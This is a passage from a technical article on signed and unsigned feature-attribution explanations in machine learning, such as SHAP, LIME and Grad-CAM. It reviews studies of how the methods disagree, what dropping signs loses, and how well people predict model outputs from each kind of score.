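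In 2017, Lundberg and Lee described this score to 30 people and asked them to divide the credit between the symptoms. The answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. This supports SHAP as a way of dividing credit among causes that people already understand. It supports SHAP charts less strongly, because the participants knew how the score was calculated and had no chart to read.

### How often do they disagree?

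Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of the 25, 21 had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree, and 19 considered a difference in sign a disagreement. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in the other. All but one thought the sizes of scores from different methods could not be compared, which fits the table above.

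From the interviews, Krishna and colleagues derived several measures, including sign agreement. It takes the k features with the largest scores in each explanation, ignoring signs, and computes

sign agreement = (features on both lists with the same sign) / k.

Sign agreement can be low even when no signs conflict, because the two methods may pick different top features. If LIME's top three are income, debt and employment, and SHAP's are income, debt and age, sign agreement can be at most ⅔ because only two features are shared. It helps to also look at feature agreement, which is the share of top features that appear on both lists, whatever their signs.

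For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a sign agreement of 0.92, so about 97% of the shared patches had matching signs. Agreement was lower for tables and lowest for text. For news articles, most pairs of the six methods tested scored below 0.1 on a stricter measure, which counts only features with the same sign and the same rank in both explanations. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement grows with the number of features and the complexity of the model.

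Later studies also find disagreement, but differ on which method is the outlier. In Krishna and colleagues' tests on text, LIME was closest to the other methods. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), which compared four methods on models that summarise news, found that LIME agreed least with the rest. Pratama and Tseng report that SHAP and LIME shared 80% of their top ten features but ordered them quite differently. That overlap is less impressive than it sounds, because two random lists of ten drawn from the 17 available features would share 59% on average.

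Two methods can agree and both be wrong, so some researchers have tested explanations against an outside standard. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared explanations for 81 datasets with the true direction of each feature's effect in the data. LIME and SHAP both did well on average, and SHAP did better, but in the worst cases LIME's directions were close to random. The standard is demanding because if a model has learned the wrong direction, a faithful explanation of it will fail. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) instead altered feature values and compared how pairs of models responded. It found that neither LIME nor SHAP captured the direction of change entirely correctly.

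Practitioners have had little to guide them when explanations conflict. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies, most of whom had used such methods. Participants often preferred Kernel SHAP, for reasons including its theory, its fit with their intuition and its popularity for tabular data. Fourteen had seen explanations disagree in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two proposed measuring how closely each explanation matched the model. The paper's figure of 86% who used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do is based on only these 14 people, and represents 12 of them.

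If LIME gives an income a positive score and SHAP gives the same income a negative one, the first things to compare are the class each chart explains, the background data used for the SHAP scores and the ranges used for the LIME scores. If a difference in these settings causes the conflict, there is no need to choose between the methods.

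## What is lost when the sign is dropped?

Without signs, a reader can no longer work out the prediction from the scores, except in a few cases. The other losses depend on where the unsigned scores came from. Some are signed scores that a designer has clipped or turned into absolute values, and others come from measures that never had a direction.

### Where unsigned scores come from

Clipping and taking absolute values both give local explanations. If aⱼ is the signed score of feature j in one prediction, the clipped score is max(aⱼ, 0) and the absolute score is |aⱼ|. The approved loan applicant has signed scores of 35 for income, −20 for debt and 5 for long employment. Clipping changes these to (35, 0, 5), and taking absolute values changes them to (35, 20, 5).

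Other importance scores are global. The default ranking in the `shap` package comes from explaining m cases, removing the signs and averaging:

Iⱼ = (1/m) Σ |φᵢⱼ|

where φᵢⱼ is the SHAP score of feature j in case i. This is the mean absolute SHAP value.

Permutation importance uses the model's errors instead of local scores. It shuffles one feature's column in the data, so that each person gets someone else's value, and measures how much worse the predictions become:

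importance of j = error with feature j shuffled − error with the original data

If the model relies on the feature, the error grows whether the feature was raising or lowering the outputs. The result for a useless feature can fall slightly below zero by chance, but the minus sign doesn't mean that the feature lowers the outputs.

Shapley effects, which Amoukou and Brunel contrast with local SHAP scores, apply the Shapley average to a share of variance:

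v(S) = Var(E[Y | X_S]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the outcome and v(S) is the share of its variation that the features in the set S account for. Knowing one more feature never reduces this share, so no feature can get a negative score. SAGE, another global measure, uses the model's average loss (a measure of its errors) instead of variance. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains, a feature's SAGE score is its contribution to the model's predictive performance.

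To compare these measures, suppose the bank has eight applicants, one for each combination of income, debt and employment, and the model scores all of them correctly.

| Measure | What it covers | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|
| Signed SHAP score | the approved applicant | −20 |
| Clipped score | the approved applicant | 0 |
| Absolute score | the approved applicant | 20 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | all eight applicants | 10 |
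| Permutation importance | all eight applicants | 10 |
| Shapley effect | all eight applicants | 0.24 |

The mean absolute SHAP value is 10 because, with all eight applicants as the background, debt scores −10 for the four who have it and +10 for the four who don't. On average, shuffling gives half of the applicants the wrong debt value, which adds 20 points of error for each of them, so the average error rises by 10. The last figure means that debt accounts for 24% of the variance in the scores. All three global figures would be the same if debt added 20 points instead of subtracting them.

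### Same scores, opposite decisions

Suppose that three applicants each start from 40 points and need 50 for a loan. (Their scores come from different models, since a high income never lowers the score in the bank's own formula.)

| Signed scores | Total | Decision | Absolute scores | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (35, −20, 5) | 60 | approve | (35, 20, 5) | (35, 0, 5) |
| (−35, 20, −5) | 20 | refuse | (35, 20, 5) | (0, 20, 0) |
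| (35, −60, 5) | 20 | refuse | (35, 60, 5) | (35, 0, 5) |

The first two applicants have the same absolute scores, and the first and third have the same clipped scores. Any rule that works out the prediction from these scores must give both applicants in a pair the same answer, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. Therefore, no rule can recover the prediction from unsigned scores, whether a person or a computer program applies it, even with the starting score and the pass mark.

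The unsigned scores still narrow down the possible totals. Three absolute scores allow eight combinations of signs, and for (35, 20, 5) the possible totals are 100, 90, 60, 50, 30, 20, −10 and −20. The first four mean approval, and income is positive in all of them. So a reader who knows only that a high income helps can get this decision right, because 35 points reach the pass mark even if debt and employment both count against the applicant.

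Clipped scores give only an upper limit on the total. With (35, 0, 5), the total is at most 80, but the zero could stand for a penalty of any size. If the clipped scores add up to less than 10, the bank must have refused the loan. Otherwise, it could have approved or refused it. Clipping does preserve the direction of scores above zero, since they were positive before clipping.

That advantage disappears if the signs are relative to whichever class the model predicted, as in the definition Rawshan and colleagues use. The second applicant's scores towards "refuse" are (35, −20, 5), which clip to (35, 0, 5), the same as the first applicant's scores towards "approve". A reader would know that income supported the decision but not what the decision was.

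Readers can guess missing signs from background knowledge more reliably when each feature usually pushes the prediction in the same direction. In the credit-risk model that Pratama and Tseng studied, the ratio of loan to income had its more common sign in 79% of 100 explained cases, the loan grade in 76%, and the loan amount in only 59%. A reader who always guessed the more common sign would be right that often. Someone who also looked at the applicant's values could do better, since low and high incomes usually push the prediction in opposite directions.

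Background knowledge can also mislead readers about a feature's direction. One of Pratama and Tseng's cases was a 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The model put the probability of default at 94%. Most people would guess that the venture added to the risk, but its score was negative, and so was the score for income. A small language model that turned the scores into prose made the same mistake about both, although its prompt included signed scores. Pratama and Tseng blame the language model's prior assumptions about lending. One case isn't enough to establish how common such errors are.

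### Why designers drop signs anyway

Researchers often drop the sign to rank features. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025), for example, uses absolute SHAP scores to measure each feature's overall contribution rather than its direction. The paper also compares SHAP with an importance measure for decision trees that is always positive, and signed scores would have made that comparison awkward. But a chart can rank features and still show the signs, by sorting its bars by absolute size and drawing the negative ones to the left.

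Unsigned charts are also simpler. All the bars point the same way, and the designer doesn't have to explain which outcome a plus sign refers to, which is easy to get wrong, as the first section showed. But the experiments in the next section suggest that this simplicity often doesn't help readers predict the model's output.

The best reason to drop the sign is that signed scores can cancel when they are averaged into a global summary. Debt scored −10 for four of the eight applicants and +10 for the other four, so its signed average is zero, even though debt changes the bank's score by 20 points. With the interventional version of SHAP, every feature's signed average is zero whenever the same people serve as both the background and the cases to explain, so signed averages can't be used to rank features. This happens because each pair of people is compared in both directions, and a feature's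 contributions in the two comparisons are equal and opposite.

Some features also have no single direction to report. Suppose a medical risk score adds 6 points if a patient's temperature is too low or too high, and a quarter of patients are too cold and a quarter too hot. Temperature then scores +3 for these patients and −3 for the rest, so its mean absolute score is 3. But a straight line fitted to risk against temperature could be flat. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi et al., 2025) uses a similar example to prove that a feature can have high global importance and no overall linear direction. A plus or minus sign next to temperature in a global chart would be misleading.

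Kim and colleagues' solution is to report direction separately. They rank features by mean absolute SHAP value, then fit a linear surrogate to the model's outputs using only the top features. Their table lists a signed coefficient and confidence interval for each of these features, along with how closely the surrogate matches the model. Temperature would have high importance but a coefficient near zero, so an analyst would know to look at the individual scores. This seems better than choosing between a ranking without signs and an average in which positive and negative scores cancel, although it gives readers more to interpret.

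### What an average of absolute scores hides

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) notes that researchers often measure global importance by aggregating local scores, although several purpose-built measures exist. Averaging absolute scores removes the signs and can also hide how large a feature's effect is. Suppose only 10% of a bank's applicants have debt, which lowers an applicant's score by 20 points. Debt then scores −18 for them and +2 for everyone else, and the mean absolute score is 3.6. If the model also adds 10 points for owning a home, and half of the applicants own one, home ownership scores +5 or −5 and its mean absolute score is 5. Home ownership therefore ranks above debt, although debt changes an applicant's score by twice as much.

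Okeson and colleagues found similar effects in real data. They ranked the features of two models by mean absolute SHAP value and by three alternatives: the range of signed scores, the same range without the top and bottom 5% of scores, and the share of cases in which a feature was among the three largest by absolute size. In a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because of a few extreme cases. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a much lower mean absolute value than capital gain (0.43 against 0.73) but was among the top three for 34% of people.

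In a second model, which predicts the risk of death, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range. Only the white cell count still ranked highly after the extremes were removed, so it probably mattered for a sizeable group of people, while the red cell count may have mattered mainly for a few outliers. Keeping the individual scores can reveal such patterns. Lundberg and colleagues combined many local explanations of a mortality model and identified rare risk factors with large effects.

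Okeson and colleagues also interviewed ten machine-learning developers in 2020. All ten used rankings by mean absolute score, even though some knew that these could miss rare but influential features. Seven of them then took part in a second study, where they examined one of the two models, first with the standard ranking and then with all four. The extra rankings made them less certain that they understood the model. The researchers had hoped for this, because the developers' first answers had relied on a handful of top features. Disagreements between rankings also gave the developers places to look for bugs. Several worried about the time this would take.

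These results are better evidence about averaging than about signs. All four rankings are unsigned, since even a range is never negative, and the developers could see the signed scores in other charts throughout. Everyone saw the standard ranking first, so some of the added doubt may have come from spending longer with the model. The participants were all experienced with explanation tools, and lay users might react differently.

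### Clipping in image heatmaps

Clipping is best known from Grad-CAM, a method that marks the parts of a picture that led a neural network to a particular class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which detect visual patterns and record in a coarse grid how strongly each one appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM first gives every pattern k a weight for the class c:

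αₖ = average over the grid of ∂y_c / ∂Aₖ

Here y_c is the network's score for the class and Aₖ is the grid for pattern k. The weight is positive if more of the pattern would raise the class score. The heatmap is then

L = ReLU( Σ αₖAₖ )

where ReLU is the clipping function.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog, and the class is "tiger cat". Stripes have a weight of +2 and floppy ears a weight of −3. In a grid cell over the cat, stripes register 0.8 and floppy ears 0.1, for a total of 1.3. In a cell over the dog, the values are 0.1 and 0.9, for a total of −2.5. Clipping sets negative totals to 0, so the dog's cell gets the same value as a cell over bare wall, which has neither feature. The heatmap highlights the cat but doesn't show that the dog counted against "tiger cat" while the wall made no difference.

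Selvaraju and colleagues clip negative values because they want only the features with a positive influence on the class, and they expect negative regions to belong to other classes. They tested clipping by drawing a box around the largest highlighted area and checking it against the object's true position. The box was wrong for 59.7% of images with clipping and 75.0% without it. A version that used the absolute values of the gradients did slightly better, at 58.2%. The results are good evidence that clipping helps to locate an object, but not that clipped heatmaps explain a prediction better. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that most of the test images contain only one class, so the test can't fully show whether a heatmap separates one class from another.

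Ribeiro and colleagues made a similar choice when they used LIME on photographs. They showed only the patches that counted towards a class and greyed out the rest, because these patches suggest why the model might predict that class. They did this for each of the model's top three classes, so a viewer could at least compare the evidence for competing classes.

Grad-CAM can also highlight the regions that count against a class, using the same formula with the gradients negated before averaging. For "tiger cat", the dog would then have a value of 2.5. Subtracting this second heatmap from the first gives back the signed values, but only if both use the same colour scale.

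Clipping made participants' reasoning less consistent in Rawshan and colleagues' study, and they raise the possibility that it also makes such heatmaps harder to interpret. But their participants worked with tables of five features and two classes, and the researchers left images to future work. In a photograph, someone who sees the cat highlighted can also see the dog and may guess that it counted against "cat", whereas a zero next to "hillshade" in a table gives a reader no similar clue. The problem may therefore be smaller for ordinary photographs than for medical scans, where a lay viewer can't tell what the unhighlighted regions contain.

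Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers visualisations of images that contained two kinds of object and asked which kind each visualisation depicted. The workers were right 61% of the time with a sharper version of Grad-CAM and 44% with an older method called guided backpropagation. The study didn't include a signed version of the Grad-CAM heatmap, so we can't tell from it whether showing the negative regions would have helped.

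## How well do people predict a model from each kind of score?

People predict a model's output better from signed scores than from clipped ones while the scores are on the screen, at least when the features are unfamiliar. Once the scores disappear, the type of score people saw makes little difference. The main evidence is an experiment by Rawshan and colleagues that used forward simulation, in which a person sees a case and predicts the model's output. A prediction counts as correct if it matches that output, even when the model is wrong.

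### The 335-person experiment

Rawshan and colleagues recruited 335 people online, with no education requirement. Each person worked with one of three datasets. In Adult Income, the model predicts whether someone has a high income from features such as age and years of education. In Forest Cover, the model predicts the type of forest from elevation, hillshade and other facts about the land. In Wine Quality, the model separates better wines from worse ones by their chemistry. Participants saw five features per case and chose between two neutral labels, such as "Type 1" and "Type 2".

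The researchers randomly gave each person no explanation, clipped importance scores or signed attributions, in the ratio 1:4:2. They gave importance scores the most weight because they expected people to reason about them in more varied ways and wanted enough examples of each. With these weights, we would expect about 48 people without an explanation, 191 with clipped scores and 96 with signed attributions. Across three datasets, that is only about 16 people without an explanation per dataset.

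Everyone completed two sessions. A session began with 10 training cases. For each one, participants predicted the output from the feature values, predicted again with the explanation if they had one, and then saw the model's answer. Next came 36 test cases without feedback, 18 with the explanation on the screen and 18 without it. (The group without explanations saw only feature values throughout.) These are the average shares of correct answers in the tests:

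| | Adult Income | Forest Cover | Wine Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed scores visible | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Clipped scores visible | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Signed scores removed | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Clipped scores removed | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| Never had an explanation | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

On Forest Cover, people shown signed bars got about 17 of 18 cases right. People shown clipped bars got 11, and people shown no bars got between 10 and 11. Guessing would give 9 if the two labels were equally common, but the paper doesn't report how common each was.

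In the appendix to Rawshan and colleagues' paper, visible signed scores had an advantage over visible clipped ones of 33 percentage points on Forest Cover and 18 on Wine Quality. Both differences were statistically significant. The advantage was small only on Adult Income, where it was 6 points and could be chance. Their summary across datasets is a poor guide to these figures because it describes the advantage as marginal, though they do warn that the pattern of significant differences varies.

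They also write that people who had trained with either kind of explanation still did significantly better than the group without explanations after the scores were removed, and they take this as a sign of lasting learning. In the appendix, the difference is significant in only one of six comparisons, for clipped scores on Wine Quality (69.1% against 61.3%). People who had trained with signed scores did slightly worse on Forest Cover than people who had never seen an explanation. On Adult Income, those trained with signed scores did 11 points better, but this difference was not significant either. The comparison group was so small that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size, so lasting learning is possible but unproven.

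The two kinds of score also did not differ significantly from each other after removal. People who trained with signed scores were 6 points ahead on Adult Income and about 2 points behind on the other two datasets.

### Why did the datasets differ so much?

Clipped scores worked nearly as well as signed ones on Adult Income, the only dataset where visible clipped scores significantly beat no explanation. A plausible reason is that most people know more education tends to go with a higher income, so they can supply the missing sign once they have worked out which label means "high income". Most people don't have similar background knowledge about the forest features.

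But the models and explanation methods also differed between datasets. Participants saw SHAP scores for a model built from many decision trees on Forest Cover, and LIME scores for the same kind of model on incomes and for a neural network on wines. Since only SHAP's scores are sure to add up correctly, the signed bars may have been a more reliable guide on Forest Cover, which would help explain the 94.7%. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of the data, because nobody saw LIME scores for Forest Cover or SHAP scores for wines.

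The researchers varied the settings to test whether their account of how people reason held in all of them, "rather than to compare conditions directly". Comparisons between groups within one dataset are still informative, because participants were randomly assigned to explanations, but comparisons across datasets are much weaker.

A comprehension screen, which removed 165 of the 500 people who took it, complicates even the comparisons within a dataset. To pass, people in the group with clipped scores had to pick the two most important features from a chart, while those in the group with signed scores had to pick the two features that counted towards "Type 2". So everyone who went on to use signed scores had already shown they could read direction from this kind of chart. Lay users who had not passed such a test would probably do worse than the participants in the table.

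The screening could also have biased the comparison if the question about direction was harder and only the more able or attentive people passed it. The group with signed scores would then probably have done better without the bars as well. It did not do so on Forest Cover or Wine Quality, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the gaps of 33 and 18 points.

### Reading the answer off the chart

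A better explanation for these gaps is that signed bars nearly reveal the model's answer. In the loan example, anyone who can add the signed scores to the starting 40 can tell that the bank approved the loan, even with the feature names and values hidden. The wine task was even easier, because participants only had to compare two colours. If the model's reference output is near the border between the two classes, the colour whose bars have the greater total length almost always indicates the model's answer.

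This is label leakage, where the explanation reveals the model's answer, so a person can predict it without understanding the model. The Forest Cover result is consistent with this. When the signed bars disappeared, accuracy fell by 38 points, to roughly the level of people who had never had an explanation. On Wine Quality, it fell by 17 points.

High accuracy with the bars visible shows that people who had passed the screen could combine several signed bars into a correct total. Someone who confused the two colours would have failed. But it doesn't show that they knew how the model would treat another case. Being able to total the bars also has limited practical value, because most software displays the prediction next to the explanation, so users don't need to work it out.

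Clipped scores reveal much less about the model's output, since the same clipped scores can belong to opposite decisions. While the scores were visible, people with signed scores could find the answer by adding them, but people with clipped scores had to fill in what clipping had removed. The 33-point gap is therefore good evidence that people can use the sign to recover the output, but weak evidence that those with signed scores understood the forest model better.

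Adding five bars by eye is quite easy, but it would be harder with a credit model that has thirty features. A single chart is enough for two classes, but a model with several classes would need a separate chart for each. The experiment also tested only clipped scores, so we don't know how well people would have done with absolute ones.

### When an explanation makes a class look too likely

Leakage can also affect which features an explanation shows. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) studied methods that score features for a chosen class, including LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. These methods give low scores to features that count against the class. A chart of only the highest-scoring features therefore omits most of the evidence against the class and makes the class look more likely than it is.

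One example is a hospital note that reads "denies chest pain". Given the whole note, the patient might have a 55% chance of readmission. If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance could appear to be 80%.

Jethani and colleagues proved that when a method computes its scores for the true class, the selected features can predict that class better on average than all the features together. This is possible only because the choice of features carries information about the true class. Computing the scores for the model's predicted class removes this average advantage, since the prediction depends only on the features. In individual cases, the selection can still make the predicted class look too likely.

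Clipping has a similar effect in the loan example. A reader who adds the clipped scores (35, 0, 5) to the starting 40 gets 80, which is 30 points above the bar. The applicant's actual score is 60, only 10 points above it. The reader would predict the decision correctly but overestimate the margin by 20 points.

As an alternative, Jethani and colleagues propose SHAP-KL, which favours features that keep all class probabilities close to their values for the complete case. They compared methods on clinical images, signals and text by measuring how well a model could predict from the selected features. They didn't test human readers, so we don't know how often people would be misled or whether SHAP-KL would help them.

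### Tests that keep the answer hidden

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had already designed an experiment to avoid leakage. They pointed out that predicting an output is trivial if the explanation reveals it, as a LIME chart does when it lists the predicted probability. So in their forward test, participants never saw explanations of the cases they had to predict.

Participants first studied 16 cases with the model's outputs but no explanations, and then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the original 16 cases again, this time with explanations, and predicted the same new cases again. The researchers estimated the benefit of the explanations as the increase in accuracy between the two rounds. Participants had to answer every question, so they could not skip cases where an explanation helped little. The researchers included equal numbers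 of cases that the model had got right and wrong, so that a person who guessed the true answer each time would match the model's output only half the time.

In a second test, called counterfactual simulation, participants saw a case, the model's output and an explanation, then predicted the output for an altered version of the case. One film review read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two". LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive scores and "sucks" a negative one. The altered review kept "funny" and "moment" and replaced "sucks" with a similar word, so the scores suggested that the output would stay positive, which it did. Five of the six answers from participants given LIME or one other kind of explanation were correct, up from three of six before they saw the explanations.

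Of the five explanation methods tested, only LIME clearly helped people predict the model on tabular data. It raised their accuracy by 11.25 percentage points over both tests combined, from an average of about 71%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 20 points. For film reviews, the gain was only 1 point. In the forward test alone, with tables and reviews combined, the gain was 5.7 points and not significant. The tabular result needs some caution because it was the only significant one of ten comparisons. If none of the methods had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about one chance in eight of at least one result this strong.

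The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics and were trained for the experiment, so they were not typical lay users. Even so, some found it hard to remember what they had learned from the explained cases when predicting new ones.

Hase and Bansal's tabular data came from the same income dataset that Rawshan and colleagues later used, and both teams explained the income model with LIME. In the later study, participants who had trained with signed scores were also about 11 points ahead of the group without explanations after the scores were removed. The match is partly coincidence, because the 2020 figure includes the counterfactual test, where people could still see the explanation of the original case. Together, the two results make it more plausible that people learn something lasting about an income model from signed scores.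 They don't show that the sign is responsible, because Hase and Bansal did not test unsigned scores.

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. LIME's average rating was 5.4 out of 7 for tables and 4.8 for film reviews, where it hardly helped people predict the model's output. The researchers found no evidence that participants predicted more accurately after seeing explanations they had rated highly. Such ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing what people can predict.

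### Can people remember the signs?

Local scores are hard to apply to new cases because they vary from case to case. Income may add 35 points for one applicant and subtract 10 for another. A global weight, which applies to every case, should be easier to remember.

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), from the same team and year as the 335-person experiment, tested such weights on models of wines or mushrooms. Online participants saw signed weights, a small decision tree that imitated the model, or a mixture of the two. To use the weights, a reader multiplies each one by its feature's value and adds up the results. The final sample was 340 people, after a screen excluded another 300. The two labels were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

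People with weights predicted about equally well whether the weights were visible or hidden. People with decision trees did much worse when the tree was hidden, dropping from 78.7% to 63.9% accuracy for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wines. With everything hidden, people who had used weights for the wines were right 72.3% of the time. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that people can internalise weights more easily than rules.

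The weights revealed less about the model's prediction than ready-made local scores do, because readers still had to do the multiplication. People who could see the weights for mushrooms were right only 65.6% of the time. The study had no group without explanations, and participants got feedback after every prediction, so some of what they remembered may have come from the feedback rather than the weights. Still, the study suggests that a short list of global weights might help people predict future cases better than a new chart for each case, if a few weights describe the model well.

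### An unsigned explanation that can't leak

Unsigned scores can be useful when readers can find the direction for themselves. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people wavy curves, each with a peak or a valley hidden among many similar shapes. A simulated AI assigned curves with a hidden peak to one class and curves with a hidden valley to the other. A coloured band marked the part of the curve that had decided the class. The band's position was unrelated to the class, so participants had to look at the shape underneath to identify the class. All participants had a university degree, and about a third reported a technical background.

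After 20 training curves with feedback, people whose band was in exactly the right place got 69.0% of 20 test curves right, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 62.5% when the band overlapped 85% of the correct region, 54.4% at 70% overlap and 52.5% at 55%. The 85% result was too uncertain to tell whether a small error in the band reduces accuracy.

Of the 51 people in the group that averaged 69.0%, 23 got at least 80% right, and many of the others were close to guessing. Only 12 of the 23 could correctly describe the pattern that decided the class. Baer and colleagues suggest that the other 11 may have learned to use the band without forming an accurate idea of the rule, or may have found the rule hard to put into words. An average of 65% for clipped scores could similarly come from some people using the scores well and others not at all.

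### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are expensive, so some researchers now use language models to make the predictions, but leakage is still a problem. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a second model learns to imitate the first model's outputs and receives explanations for both the training cases and the new ones. This setup is closer to the tests with visible bars than to Hase and Bansal's forward test.

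In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) showed explanations only for the learning examples, but still found two ways that language models could score well without using them properly. First, the language models could solve the task themselves. On several datasets, they matched more than 70% of a text classifier's outputs when they knew only the task and the class names. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so always giving the true answer would have scored 50%. The language models must therefore have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Adding LIME scores for individual words improved their scores only slightly.

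Second, explanations could reveal what the labels meant. Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with codes such as "Class_0", much as the wine study used "Type 1" and "Type 2". They tested a deliberately useless explanation that only revealed which class each code stood for. It beat every other explanation in that comparison, all of which described the concepts a classifier had used. They recommend including an explanation like this in every such test. For signed bars, the equivalent would be a single bar that points to the model's answer. People would probably score close to 100% with it, which would make the 94.7% on Forest Cover look less impressive.

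Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, reduced the risk of leakage by explaining one answer and testing predictions of another. Three small language models answered questions about short passages. A larger model was given a small model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a different question about the same passage, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. Some explanations were unsigned and named only the most influential sentence or word in the passage. Naming the sentence raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the small model's answer by 10 to 17 percentage points, but naming the word changed it by about 1 point at most.

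The small models' own step-by-step reasoning helped more, adding 18 to 24 points. But the reasoning from the model with the largest gain also helped to predict the other two models, adding 18 points on average, compared with 24 for the model itself. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the passage, which would help anyone answer the second question, rather than from information about how that model worked.

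## How do people reason with signed and unsigned scores?

People who see signed scores mostly compare the bars on the two sides and choose the side with more. People who see clipped scores use several different methods, and some ignore the scores altogether. Rawshan and colleagues identified these methods by listening to 20 students reason aloud, then built a computer model of each method and checked which one best matched the answers of the 335 people in their accuracy experiment. The students' comments are good evidence that the methods exist, but the estimates of how common each one is are much less certain because they depend on the computer models.

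### Twenty students think aloud

The students were 23 years old on average and studied a variety of subjects. Each worked through two sessions of ten cases and saw a different one of three displays in each: feature values alone, values with clipped scores, or values with signed scores. The cases followed the same steps as the training cases in the larger experiment. The students described their thinking throughout, and two of the researchers sorted the transcripts by strategy.

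Students without scores picked a few features that seemed to matter and ignored the rest, although there were only five features. One assumed that "vinegar taint" (the acetic acid in a wine) was related to the answer and looked at nothing else.

With signed scores, every student eventually added up the bars for each class and chose the class with the larger total. They usually looked at the longest bars first and turned to the short ones only when the two sides were close. One student judged which colour there was more of. Because each student saw only two of the three displays, "every student" probably means fewer than 20 people.

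The students used three strategies with clipped scores. Some looked at the features with the longest bars and tried to recall earlier cases with similar values. For example, a student who saw that alcohol and sulphates mattered most for a wine would recall another wine with similar amounts of both and give the same answer.

Others supplied the missing signs themselves, using their experience to decide which class each feature value pointed to, and then added up the bars as if the scores were signed. One student thought that high sulphates pointed to Label 2 but chose Label 1 because the other bars together outweighed the sulphates bar.

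A few students looked for patterns in the bars and ignored the feature values. One student's rule was to answer "Type 1" whenever vinegar taint had a longer bar than alcohol.

Some students became confused and stopped using the scores. One had relied on the clipped bars to see which values were important, but stopped towards the end because "sometimes it was wrong anyway". These students went back to watching a few favourite features, as the students without scores did.

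One weakness of the think-aloud study is that a student who saw signed scores in the first session could have carried the habit of adding up into the second session, with clipped scores. In the larger experiment, each person saw only one kind of score, and adding up was still the most common match for clipped scores, so the habit probably doesn't depend on having seen signed scores first.

People don't all use signed scores in the same way. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also ran a think-aloud study in which 24 students saw signed global weights. Some students roughly multiplied the weights by the feature values and added up the largest products. Others remembered only whether each weight was positive or negative, and judged from the bars whether each value was high or low. In the researchers' simulations, remembering directions worked better for wines (73.3% correct against 48.1%), while rough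 arithmetic worked better for mushrooms (62.7% against 52.8%). They suggest that the larger numbers in the wine data made mental arithmetic harder. A local signed score already includes the multiplication, which may be why the students who saw such scores disagreed so little.

### Why matching bar patterns fails

The length of an unsigned bar depends on the feature's value, but very different values can produce bars of the same length. For example, if a model favours "Type 2" for wines with a lot of alcohol and "Type 1" for wines with little, a strong wine and a weak one can have equally long bars for alcohol.

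| Wine | Alcohol | Signed alcohol score towards Type 2 | Length of the unsigned bar | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13% | +0.5 | 0.5 | Type 2 |
| B | 9% | −0.5 | 0.5 | Type 1 |

If vinegar taint has a bar of 0.2 in both cases, the two charts look the same. The student who compared the bars for vinegar and alcohol would give the same answer for both wines and get one of them wrong. A glance at the alcohol content would tell them apart. (The bar for wine B would survive clipping if the scores were relative to the predicted class, as in Rawshan and colleagues' definition, because low alcohol supports the answer "Type 1".)

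The strategy has some value. If a model rejects wines mostly because of vinegar and accepts them mostly because of alcohol, the longest bar is a clue to its answer. But a person who relies on the bar ignores the feature values, which are on the same screen and are usually more informative.

Baer and colleagues found something similar in their experiment with curves and coloured bands. When asked what pattern the AI used, some participants described only the colouring, for instance that the AI "focused on the hot areas", and not the curve underneath, whose shape decided the class. Even in the group whose bands were in exactly the right place, only 14 of 51 people named the correct pattern, while 31 named a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the curve.

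### CoAX, a model of a forgetful reader

Rawshan and colleagues turned the strategies into a cognitive model called CoAX, a program meant to reproduce people's reasoning and mistakes. It builds on instance-based learning theory, which *Applying Generative Artificial Intelligence to cognitive models of decision making* describes as an account of how people make decisions from remembered examples instead of abstract rules.

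CoAX stores each training case with the model's answer. When a new case arrives, each stored case gets a weight

S = exp(−αd + A), with A = −λ ln(Δt)

where d is the distance between the feature values of the two cases and Δt is the time since the person saw the stored one. α says how quickly the weight falls with distance, and λ says how quickly memories fade. Rawshan and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for everyone, so a case from four steps back counts half as much as one from the previous step. If A falls below a threshold, the case is forgotten and gets no vote. This is a simple version of the theory. The one in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* also adds random noise to each memory and strengthens memories that a person has met repeatedly.

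The strategy of recalling similar cases shows how the parts work together. Suppose a new wine has alcohol and sulphate values of 0.8 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and these are the two features with the longest bars. The person remembers two wines:

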